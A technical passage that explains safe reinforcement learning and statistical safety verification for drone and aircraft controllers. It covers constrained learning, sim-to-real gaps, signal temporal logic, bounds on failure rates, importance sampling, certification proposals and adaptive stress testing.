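Suppose a normal flight by A is better than a flight by B, and a flight by B is better than a crash. The continuity axiom then requires that at some crash probability, flying with A is exactly as good as flying with B at no risk of a crash. With a crash penalty of 850 points, that probability is 2%. Someone who would accept no additional crash risk for 20 points rejects this axiom, and no finite penalty represents that person's view.

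Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. A limit on the crash rate violates this. Under a limit of 1%, B is acceptable and A is not. Now suppose each policy is mixed with staying on the ground, so that a coin toss decides whether the drone flies. A's crash rate per planned flight falls from 2% to 1%, which makes A acceptable and, because its average return is higher, preferable to B.

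Skalse and Abate note that for any fixed policy that gives one definite command in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Training on reward can therefore produce a safe controller. But the same reward may rank suboptimal policies poorly by safety. Training rarely finds the optimum in complex tasks, so a reviewer almost always has to judge a suboptimal policy. The requirement is also often a threshold, which weighted sums handle worst.

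### Constrained learning

If one number can't hold both performance and a safety threshold, an obvious remedy is to keep two. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward and at least one separate cost, with a limit on each cost:

$$\max_\pi\, J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. If the cost is undiscounted and equals 1 for a flight that ends in a crash and 0 for any other flight, $J_c$ is the crash rate. A limit of 0.01 then allows an average of at most one crash per hundred flights.

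Many training methods handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that converts cost into lost reward. They train the policy to maximise

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

and adjust the multiplier as they go, with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

The penalty weight λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it. In effect, the program searches for the crash penalty that the designer would otherwise have to guess.

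With only policies A and B available and a limit of 1%, the search leads to λ = 850. Below that value, A scores higher and breaks the limit, so λ rises; above it, B scores higher and λ falls. The best solution is to choose between A and B by coin toss before each flight, which gives a crash rate of exactly 1% and an average of 288.5 points. But at λ = 850, A, B and every mixture of them have the same score. Training on the combined reward with a fixed penalty is therefore unreliable even with the correct multiplier, because it might return A, which breaks the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains this problem in general terms.

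The relative speed of the adjustments also matters. In the post's example, which has one state and two actions, the policy settles on the right mixture if the multiplier adapts faster than the policy, but keeps swinging between the two extremes if the multiplier adapts more slowly. According to the post, nearly all published methods that use two speeds adapt the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

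As the post also observes, random choice makes decisions harder to reproduce and explain. An investigator would have to accept that the drone flew the crash-prone policy that day because it was picked at random. Requiring a policy without randomness avoids this problem, but checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

More important for a safety review, a limit on expected cost is still a limit on an average. The coin-tossing solution meets it even though half its flights carry a 2% risk. When the cost counts unsafe time steps, an average limit of one per flight is met if every flight strays outside its permitted speed range for one step. It is also met if 999 flights are faultless and one spends 1,000 steps below its minimum altitude. Discounting costs also gives late violations less weight, just as discounting rewards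 does.

A limit of zero on the expected cost would in principle rule out violations in the conditions the simulator draws from, except for events of probability zero. In practice, the training program estimates the expected cost from a finite number of flights and usually has to commit violations to learn what causes them. Stricter formulations limit the probability of entering an unsafe state or the cost at each step, but a learner that estimates those quantities from samples has the same problems.

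### Constrained learners in fixed-wing flight

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) compares several of these methods on a simulated aircraft weighing about 7 kg. The aircraft starts at a height of 500 m and must pass five waypoints 100 m apart, each shifted at random by up to 25 m sideways and vertically from the one before. It must keep its speed between 15 and 20 m/s, its pitch within set limits and its height above 400 m. Each time step outside those limits counts as one violation, and a single violation makes the episode unsafe.

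The reward contains none of these limits. The aircraft earns 0.01 points for every metre it gets closer to the next waypoint and up to 1 point for passing near it, so a perfect flight earns roughly 10 points. The episode ends if the aircraft hits the ground, but flying below 400 m does not affect the reward.

Squires and colleagues used one learner that ignores cost and four that account for it. The first of these four uses a Lagrange multiplier, and the second uses a multiplier that varies with the state. The third restricts each update to changes that should keep the estimated cost within its limit. The fourth adjusts individual commands using a learned cost estimate. They also trained a policy under a barrier override, which replaces any command that would fail a mathematical safety condition. They repeated every experiment five times.

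| Method | Reward | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learner | highest | highest cost, throughout training |
| Lagrange multiplier | did not solve the task | cost near zero only towards the end |
| Constrained updates | did not solve the task | cost near zero only towards the end |
| State-dependent multiplier | far below the unconstrained learner | cost reduced, violations continued |
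| Learned command correction | fell once the correction started | no improvement from the correction |
| Barrier override | close to the unconstrained learner | no unsafe episodes |

Each of the five learners without the override had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes. That count includes early exploration, so it doesn't measure how safely the finished policies would fly. The cost over time is more informative. The unconstrained learner earned the highest reward of any learner, but its cost stayed high to the end of training.

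Squires and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, the aircraft could not reach some waypoints without breaking the pitch limit. At the maximum allowed pitch of 10°, it gains about 17 m over 100 m, but the next waypoint could be 25 m higher. Second, breaking the speed limit raised the discounted return because the rewards arrived sooner, even though the reward formula had no explicit bonus for speeding. At 25 m/s, the aircraft covers 100 m in 40 steps instead of the 50 it needs at 20 m/s. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99, rewards that come ten steps earlier are worth about 10% more.

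Reward was slightly lower with the override, probably because the policy could no longer pursue the unreachable waypoints. Cruder versions of the override earned nearly the same reward as the most refined one, and Squires and colleagues suspect the policy learned to avoid triggering them. The absence of violations is much stronger evidence of safety than a low average cost, but it depends on a model of the aircraft that omits wind and sensor error.

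A separate car task shows that a cost function can be as badly designed as a reward function. A simulated car on a two-lane road earns up to 1 point per step for driving close to 70 miles per hour. Each step in which the car speeds, follows too closely or leaves the road adds 1 to the cost. The episode ends if the car leaves the road or comes within a minimum distance of the car ahead. Following too closely for 300 steps therefore adds 300 to the cost, while driving off the road at once adds only 1. Some of the policies trained to reduce cost learned to end the episode early.

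The unconstrained learner had a high total cost in this task but the fewest unsafe episodes of the five learners without the override. It avoided crashes because they cut off its reward, but it ignored violations that let the episode continue. Total cost and the number of unsafe episodes therefore rank the methods differently. A reviewer given only one of these figures should ask for the other and for the number of crashes.

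### From the simulator to the real drone

All the averages so far come from simulated flights. Good results in simulation did not carry over to a real drone for most policies trained with Neuroflight, a Boston University system for training neural networks to control a racing quadrotor. These policies turn the pilot's desired rotation rates into four motor commands. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) report in *How to Train Your Quadrotor* that Neuroflight's developers trained dozens of policies that performed well in simulation, but only one was controllable on the real drone.

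When Mysore and colleagues tested learned policies on a real drone, the one usable policy produced oscillations at around 330 Hz, and the motors became so hot that they had to cut their tests short. They blame the reward, which adds five terms on very different scales. The drone earns 1 point for each degree per second by which it reduces its rotation error. It loses a million points if a motor command exceeds full power by a thousandth, and it can lose a billion if a motor is switched off while the drone rotates. When the error is small, the drone earns a bonus of up to 1,000 points for low motor power. At about a third of full power, that bonus is 660 points per step, while changing a motor's command by 5% of full power at every step loses only 5. Rapid switching therefore reduced the reward very little, but the policies flew smoothly in simulation, so the small penalty had no visible effect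 there.

They compared it with a conventional controller, tuned separately for the simulator and the drone, and with policies trained on a new reward.

| Controller | Rotation error in simulation | Rotation error on the drone | Current on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11.4°/s | 5.0°/s | 8.1 A |
| Best Neuroflight policy | 7.3°/s | 5.2°/s | 22.9 A |
| Policies with the new reward, average | 6.8°/s | 4.2°/s | 5.9 A |

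In simulation, the Neuroflight policy's error was about a third smaller than the conventional controller's, so a developer comparing the two on simulated error would have chosen the policy. On the real drone, the policy's error was slightly larger than the conventional controller's, it drew almost three times as much current, and it overheated.

The new reward scores rotation error, motor power and smoothness between 0 and 1, adds 0.001 to each, caps the results at 1, and takes their geometric mean:

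$$r=\sqrt[3]{r_1\,r_2\,r_3}$$

Two perfect scores and a zero have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a geometric mean of 0.10 under this rule, so the policy can't make up for violent motor commands by tracking the pilot's wishes more closely. The rule prevents this offsetting only within a single time step. The return still adds up the steps, and the expected return averages over flights, so a policy like A could still outrank a policy like B.

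Mysore and colleagues judged all the policies they trained this way fit to fly on the real drone, based on test flights by their pilot. The reward probably explains only part of this result, because they also gave the network more information, including its own last command, and trained it on commands closer to those of a human pilot. Some policies still jerked in roll or pitch when the pilot commanded a sharp turn in yaw, and the pilot had to recover.

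Mysore and colleagues stopped training after about a million steps, although the simulated scores were still improving. Policies that trained for longer did better in simulation but often flew worse on the real drone, with noisier motor commands. The researchers suspect that these policies had adapted to peculiarities of the simulator, and describe the finding as preliminary. If it holds, choosing the policy with the highest simulated return would often mean choosing one that flies worse.

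## Writing safety requirements and estimating how often they fail

To measure how often an aircraft violates its safety requirements, someone must first write those requirements in terms of the aircraft's motion. The list should start from the hazards of the planned operation, because a list copied from the reward formula would leave out whatever the formula leaves out.

### Unsafe states, deadlines and operating conditions

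The simplest requirement names a set of states that the aircraft must stay out of, such as those below the 400 m altitude floor in Squires and colleagues' waypoint task. A stall requirement is harder to write because no single minimum speed works for all maneuvers. In a level turn banked at 60°, a wing stalls at a speed about 41% higher than in straight flight, so the unsafe set has to depend on bank angle as well as speed.

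For traffic, the usual unsafe set is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), which Katz and colleagues define as two aircraft coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They put the chance that an NMAC is also a collision below 10%. The definition places a cylinder around each aircraft, much larger than the aircraft itself, which lets a simulator treat aircraft as points. The cylinder's size comes from crewed aircraft, and some researchers have proposed smaller cylinders for small drones, so NMAC rates are comparable only if they are based on the same cylinder.

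Regulators also use the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. For TCAS, the system airliners carry today, simulations give a ratio of about 1/8 when one aircraft has it and 1/62 when both do and their pilots follow the advice.

Requirements need deadlines as well as unsafe sets, because a drone that never takes off stays out of every unsafe set. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) requires a simulated quadrotor to be above 0.92 m within one second, to stay above that height until the flight ends at five seconds, and never to exceed 1.5 m.

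Finally, a requirement needs to specify operating conditions, because no aircraft can be guaranteed to stay above 400 m in an arbitrarily strong downdraught. The conditions might be wind up to 10 m/s, position errors up to 3 m and at most one other aircraft nearby. Ranges like these are not enough to estimate how often the requirement fails, because that also depends on how common each wind speed is within its range.

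### Signal temporal logic

Requirements in plain English can be ambiguous. "Hold airspeed within 5%" could refer to every instant or to the average, and to the whole flight or only its end. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language that removes this ambiguity. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Maler and Nickovic (2004). An STL formula combines comparisons, such as "airspeed is at least 475", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment from *a* to *b*" and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment from *a* to *b*".

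Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, wrote an airspeed requirement for a policy that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. The target is 500 ft/s, each flight lasts 60 seconds, and the speed must stay within 5% of the target for the last ten:

$$G_{[50,60]}\left(\frac{|V_t-500|}{500}\le 0.05\right)$$

The reward includes a bonus for being within the same 5%, but the bonus accumulates over the whole flight, so a policy can collect most of it and still violate the requirement at the end.

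STL also gives each flight a number, its robustness ρ, which is the margin by which the flight meets the requirement. For "at every moment", robustness is the smallest margin at any moment:

$$\rho=\min_{50\le t\le 60}\left(0.05-\frac{|V_t-500|}{500}\right)$$

Here is an invented trace of the last ten seconds, sampled every two:

| Time (s) | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
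| Airspeed (ft/s) | 510 | 506 | 497 | 488 | 492 | 499 |
| Error | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Margin | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

The robustness is 0.026, or 13 ft/s. If the reading at 56 seconds were 470 instead of 488, its margin and the robustness would both fall to −0.01, or −1%. The flight would then violate the requirement, although its average margin would still be about +3%.

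"At some moment" and "or" take the largest margin instead of the smallest. Two aircraft avoid an NMAC if they are far enough apart horizontally or vertically. At 300 ft horizontally and 150 ft vertically, the horizontal margin is −200 ft and the vertical one is +50 ft, so the pair is safe by 50 ft. When a formula mixes feet with degrees or knots, the margins need a common scale, such as each margin divided by its limit. The choice of scale affects which flight looks closest to failure but not which flights fail. Sampled readings can miss a dip in the margin between them, so the sampling interval has to be short compared with how fast the aircraft's state can change.

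### What to report beside the average return

The violation rate, the share of flights with negative robustness, is the most direct measure of how often a requirement fails. Average robustness is a poor substitute because it can be the same for controllers that fail at different rates. Beirami and Islam compared two filters that correct the policy's throttle commands. In their hardest scenario, both had an average robustness of 0.017, but 75% of flights met the requirement with one filter and 95% with the other.

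Those percentages come from 20 flights each, so the comparison is between five violations and one. If the six violations had been distributed at random among the 40 flights, the better filter would have had at most one of them about 9% of the time. The result suggests that the filters differ but does not establish it.

A violation rate also depends on what counts as a violation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for simulated ground robots as a customer would, with no access to the networks' internals. A car-like robot completed its task in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of them. A robot can also avoid violations by giving up early, so the paper counts an episode as failed if the robot misses the goal or exceeds the budget.

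The size of that budget can determine the result. For one policy controlling a four-legged robot, the average upper bound on the failure rate across nine disturbance settings was 80% with a budget of 25 cost points per episode and 3% with a budget of 100. For an aircraft, a requirement that forbids even one step below the altitude floor leaves no budget to choose.

The smallest margin in a set of flights shows how close the policy came to failing, or how badly it failed. More flights can lower this margin but never raise it, so it should be reported with the number of flights. The average margin over the worst 5% of flights is steadier. Scores can be averaged the same way. For example, with no crash penalty, delivery-drone policy A scores 300 points on a normal flight and 150 in a crash, while policy B always scores 280. If A crashes in more than 1 of every 150 flights, its average score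 over the worst 5% is lower than B's.

| | A, crashing in 2% of flights | A, crashing in 0.1% of flights | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 297 | 299.9 | 280 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 240 | 297 | 280 |

At a 2% crash rate, B has the better tail average, although A had the better plain average. At 0.1%, crashes make up only a fiftieth of the worst 5%, and A leads again. The ranking switches at a crash rate of about 0.67%. Tail averages are therefore useful for failures about as common as the tail is wide, but rarer failures have little effect on them. They are also more informative when applied to safety margins than to returns, an approach that *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) develops for STL robustness.

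Training is also random, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies that fail at different rates. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reading any success rate together with the number of trials and the number of independent training runs. GS and colleagues trained one policy per method and task, so their results describe those networks and not the methods. Such results are enough for approving one fixed network, but not for a developer who plans to retrain the network every month and rely on old test results.

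Choosing the seed with the best test record can also make a controller look safer than it is. Suppose ten networks, trained from different seeds, each fail in 1% of flights, and the developer flies each one 100 times. There is a 99% chance that at least one completes all its flights without a failure. A developer who picks that network has to test it again on new flights before quoting a failure rate.

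### What failure-free flights prove

Suppose each flight fails independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that *N* flights all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula for robot trials and the first two values below.

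| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Beirami and Islam's unfiltered policy met its requirement in all 20 flights under normal conditions, but a policy that fails an average of one flight in eight could produce the same result.

When some flights fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures in *N* flights would have a 5% chance. GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes it takes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The number is 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. A policy whose true failure rate is just under the limit therefore needs far more testing than one well below it.

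Bounds on the average return can be much weaker than bounds on the failure rate. In one of GS and colleagues' tests, a policy averaged 21.7 points over 10,000 episodes, but the guaranteed lower bound on its true average was −278. The width of this bound grows with the range of possible returns, which works out to about 20,000 points in this test. A failure indicator is either 0 or 1, so the same episodes bound the failure rate within a fraction of a percentage point.

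Counting failures in real aircraft is impractical when the failures are very rare. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour, the order of magnitude that aviation uses for catastrophic failures, takes 3 billion hours without a failure. According to Katz and colleagues, the world's jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year, so this equals 40 years of all jet traffic. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on 10,000 processors would need less than two weeks. That much computing costs money but is feasible, so the main limit on the estimate becomes the quality of the simulator.

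Measuring a failure rate takes more flights than bounding it. A count of failures has a random error of about its square root, so measuring the rate with a 10% error requires about 100 failures. If a failure happens once in a million flights, that takes about 100 million flights.

### Encounter models and importance sampling

Engineers have dealt with this problem longest in collision avoidance. They simulate traffic with an encounter model, which generates pairs of aircraft whose paths cross as they do in real airspace. The models behind ACAS X come from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues describe them as having two probabilistic networks. The first samples the starting situation and preserves dependencies, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. The second samples how each aircraft's motion changes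 from one moment to the next.

Almost all the encounters it generates are harmless. Importance sampling draws dangerous ones more often and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of encounter *x* in real traffic, $q(x)$ its density in the test, and $\ell(x)$ equal to 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. Each simulated encounter receives the weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$. The average of the weighted results is then correct, because *q* cancels:

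$$\mathbb{E}_q[w\,\ell]=\int \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\int \ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx=P_{\text{fail}}$$

The cancellation works only if *q* is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real encounter in 1,000 is close and the rest are ordinary, and that the test draws half its encounters from each group. Each close encounter has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary one 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Out of 10,000 simulated encounters, 50 close ones end in an NMAC and no ordinary one does. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. A simulation that drew encounters at their real frequencies would have needed about 5 million of them to produce 50 NMACs.

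This result is less precise than it looks, because a single NMAC among the ordinary encounters would have added 1.998/10,000 to the estimate and made it 21 times as high. Finding none in 5,000 ordinary encounters doesn't rule out that they sometimes occur. Importance sampling is efficient only to the extent that the tester already knows where the failures are.

Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that includes this risk. They mix the targeted distribution with the real one, so that *q* never falls below a fixed share of *p* and no weight exceeds a maximum $W_{\max}$. With a confidence of 1 − β, their proof gives

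$$P_{\text{fail}}\le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

where $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. In the example above, the last term alone is 0.17% at 95% confidence. The guaranteed bound is therefore about 170 times the estimate, and worse than the 0.03% that 10,000 clean, unweighted encounters would support.

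The method does better with more simulations. For their quadrotor altitude requirement, Dietrich and colleagues ran a million simulations and obtained a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary counting. The true rate, estimated from 100 million further runs, was about 1.37%. That is one failure in every 73 flights, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method works for rates near one in a million.

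### The cross-entropy method

The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in real traffic. Nobody can write it down in advance, because that requires knowing the failure probability being estimated. The cross-entropy method, which Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* as an adaptive form of importance sampling, approximates this distribution in rounds.

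The tester chooses a family of distributions $q_\theta$ with adjustable settings θ, such as the average and spread of the distance at which two aircraft would pass if neither reacted. In each round the simulator flies a batch of encounters, and the program keeps the most dangerous tenth, which need not contain any NMAC yet. It then chooses the settings that make those encounters most likely:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst }10\%} w_i\,\log q_\theta(x_i)$$

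For a bell-shaped distribution, this means taking the weighted average and spread of the selected encounters. The average passing distance might fall from 12,000 ft to 5,000, then 1,800, then 600, at which point NMACs are common. The estimate comes from a final, separate batch with fixed settings.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to software that predicts an airliner's path. Its first round already samples waypoints unusually close together, one nautical mile apart on average, so that the testing program has some failures to learn from.

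The method can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. If the first batch contains many near misses between crossing aircraft but none during overtaking, later rounds draw more and more crossings. The final estimate then omits the overtaking failures, even though its apparent error is small. Mixing in encounters from the real distribution, as Dietrich and colleagues do, means overtaking cases can still be drawn, but it doesn't make them frequent.

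### How the assumptions break

All of these bounds assume independent flights. A simulator can provide them if it resets before each flight and draws new starting conditions and disturbances, as GS and colleagues did. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 flights but reuses 20 recorded wind fields, and the policy's failures depend mainly on the wind. The flights then amount to about 20 independent tests, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% instead of 0.03%. Tests of real aircraft can also lack independence, because flights share a battery, a calibration, a pilot or an afternoon's weather.

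The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the number of flights and stopped changing the policy before testing began. A developer who corrects the policy after each failure and reruns the same flights until they all succeed has shown only that the policy can fly those flights.

The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the simulation. If gusty days make up 1% of the simulated flights and 10% of the real ones, and the policy fails only on gusty days, the real failure rate is ten times the measured one. Small changes can matter just as much. GS and colleagues trained a policy for a robot that must reach a goal. Without disturbances, it failed in 2.9% of episodes, which met their 5% limit. Random actuator errors raised the rate only to 3.0%, but sensor noise of 5% of each sensor's range raised it to 39%. Encounter models have the same weakness. Katz and colleagues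 note that new types of aircraft may have too little flight data for a model, so designers have to rely on expert judgement.

The last assumption is that the simulator is faithful, and simulating more flights can't make up for one that isn't. If the simulator has a 1% chance of omitting some effect, such as a propeller's wake, that would cause a crash once in 10,000 real flights, that possibility alone adds one in a million to the expected crash rate, however many flights are simulated. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated crash rates were a poorer guide to reality than simulated lap times, which suggests that the chance of such an omission is higher than 1%.

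### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems on statistical evidence of this kind. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure probability. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit. A clear advantage for aircraft is that the developer, who profits from a lenient limit, no longer sets it.

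In the second stage, where the difficulties lie, the proposal uses a tool named RoMA to make many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a camera image. For each copy, RoMA records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, rescales them if they don't, and uses the distribution to calculate the probability of a value high enough to count as a failure. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't require those results to follow a particular distribution.

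Levy and Perl use a limit of $10^{-9}$, which on a normal curve lies six standard deviations from the average. A test with 10,000 altered copies seldom produces a value more than four standard deviations from the average, so the check for normality can't cover the part of the curve that determines the result. The problem is worse in flight, where behaviour can change abruptly when a wing stalls or a motor reaches its limit. If one altered input in a million triggers such a change, a test with 10,000 copies will miss it 99% of the time, and the failure rate estimated from the fitted curve may be a thousand times too low.

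Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite problem. To bring its error margin down to $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, the developer needs

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2\,(10^{-9})^2}\approx 2.3\times10^{18}$$

sampled inputs. At a million a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but at this limit it makes certification impossible in practice. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion clean samples for the same confidence.

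They compared RoMA with an exact count on ACAS Xu networks of 300 neurons. RoMA's results differed by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The 1% means one percentage point, because in a related comparison they describe 94.44% against a true 94.61% as a deviation of 0.17%. An error of one percentage point would be ten million times the proposed limit.

The units don't match either, because the limit applies to an hour of operation and RoMA measures failures per altered input. A policy that issues 90 commands a second makes 324,000 decisions an hour. At a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per decision, and if any wrong decision could cause a crash, the aircraft could crash about once in 3,000 hours. Most single errors are harmless because the next command corrects them, but some push the aircraft into a state where further errors are more likely. Tests on separate inputs reveal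 neither effect. RoMA also needs a list of possible answers of which some are wrong, so it suits ACAS Xu's five advisories but not a motor command between 0 and 1.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's automatic emergency braking, but they call the example a proof of concept and leave certification of a real deployed system to future work. They also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures, so an unsafe system can pass certification.

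## Searching for conditions that make the controller fail

Adversarial testing searches for conditions that the controller can't handle, whereas most randomly drawn flights test conditions that it handles easily. The two kinds of test can lead to opposite conclusions, as Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) found in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*. They tested two neural networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, that keep a car about two seconds behind the car in front. In 10 simulated hours behind a lead car that performed pre-written manoeuvres, neither network had a collision, and the imitation-trained network looked safer.

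Kuutti and colleagues then trained a third network to drive the lead car and rewarded it for making the gap short. In 50,000 episodes against each network, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained network and 16 with the other. Training pushed the lead car towards crashes, so these counts aren't failure rates for ordinary traffic. The tests did show that the imitation-trained network kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even while the car ahead was braking.

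### What the search may change, and by how much

A tester must first decide which conditions the search will vary: the starting state, the wind, sensor errors, other aircraft, or faults in the aircraft itself. Engineers often set such conditions by hand. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a simulated quadrotor with three thrusters weakened by 10–20% and the fourth strengthened by 10%. The learned controller, which had never trained with this fault, still recovered from considerable pushes, but from a smaller range than with healthy thrusters. A model-based controller that had no information about the fault failed in almost every push test.

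For their hardest airspeed scenario, Beirami and Islam combined several changes: a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, a limit on how fast the command could change, noisy and delayed signals, and a jump in the target speed. If a controller fails under such a combination, the tester can find out which change caused the failure by repeating the flight with each change removed in turn.

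The search also needs limits, because a strong enough gust can crash any aircraft. Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead car's braking to 6 m/s² and its acceleration to 2 m/s². They also varied its speed range. The reinforcement-trained network never collided when the lead car stayed between 17 and 30 m/s, the range in which both networks had trained. All 16 of its collisions came from tests in which the lead car could reach 35 m/s. These collisions count against the network only if the operator plans to drive at those speeds.

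*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody can say what the correct output would be. The tester changes a flight in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks for that effect. For example, if the tester mirrors an encounter so that the intruder comes from the left instead of the right, a collision avoidance network should mirror its turn, unless it follows a right-of-way rule. A mismatch reveals a fault, but both turns could be wrong even if they match.

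### Falsification

If the safety requirement has a robustness value ρ, the margin by which a flight meets it, the tester can search for the disturbance *w* that makes this margin smallest:

$$\min_{w\in W}\ \rho\bigl(\text{flight}(w)\bigr)$$

Here *W* is the set of permitted disturbances. This is falsification, and any flight with a negative margin is a counterexample.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 400 m and the tester controls the strength and timing of a downdraught. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a downdraught of 4 m/s leaves a margin of 60 m in level flight but only 25 m during a turn, so the search continues with turns. At 6 m/s the margin is 5 m, and at 7 m/s it is −8 m, which is a violation found on the fourth flight. Pass-or-fail results could not have guided the search to it, because the first three flights all passed.

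*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists several general-purpose optimisers that researchers use to search for failures, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. A search can still settle on the worst downdraught during turns and never try one during landing. It also gets little guidance when the safety margin stays large until the wing suddenly stalls.

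Falsification looks for the most severe violation, which may be extremely unlikely. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No controller could have prevented the collision, so it reveals little about the controller being tested.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues therefore search for the most likely path to a failure. Their method, adaptive stress testing, treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. The controller under test stays fixed while a second learner chooses the disturbances.

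At each time step, the second learner picks a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error. The simulator applies it, lets the controller respond, and returns how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The flight ends at a failure or a time limit. The learner then uses its total score to choose better disturbances in later flights.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give the reward in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. With its likelihood term written out, it is

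$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the flight has reached a failure}\\ -\alpha-\beta f(s) & \text{if time runs out without a failure}\\ \log P(a)-\eta h(s) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of the disturbance *a*, α is a large penalty, and *f* and *h* are optional hints, such as the remaining distance between two aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Without the hints, the score of a failing flight is therefore the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence of disturbances.

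In an invented example, the air at each of ten steps is calm with 90% probability, gusty with 9% and severely gusty with 1%.

| Ten steps of wind | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calm | no failure | 35% | −1.05 |
| Three gusts, seven calm steps | failure | 0.035% | −7.96 |
| Two severe gusts, eight calm steps | failure | 0.0043% | −10.05 |

Each row describes one particular order of gusts. With α = 20, the calm flight scores −21.05 and the flight with three gusts scores highest. The three-gust flight is eight times as likely as the flight with two severe gusts, so an engineer would want to know about it first.

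Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They counted an NMAC as a failure. The simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. Much of its internal state was hidden, so the learner chose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, which are the values from which a program computes its random numbers. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the learner could return to a promising one and vary what came next.

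It did this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices made so far. The algorithm estimates each branch's value from simulated flights, follows branches with higher estimates more often, and gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried.

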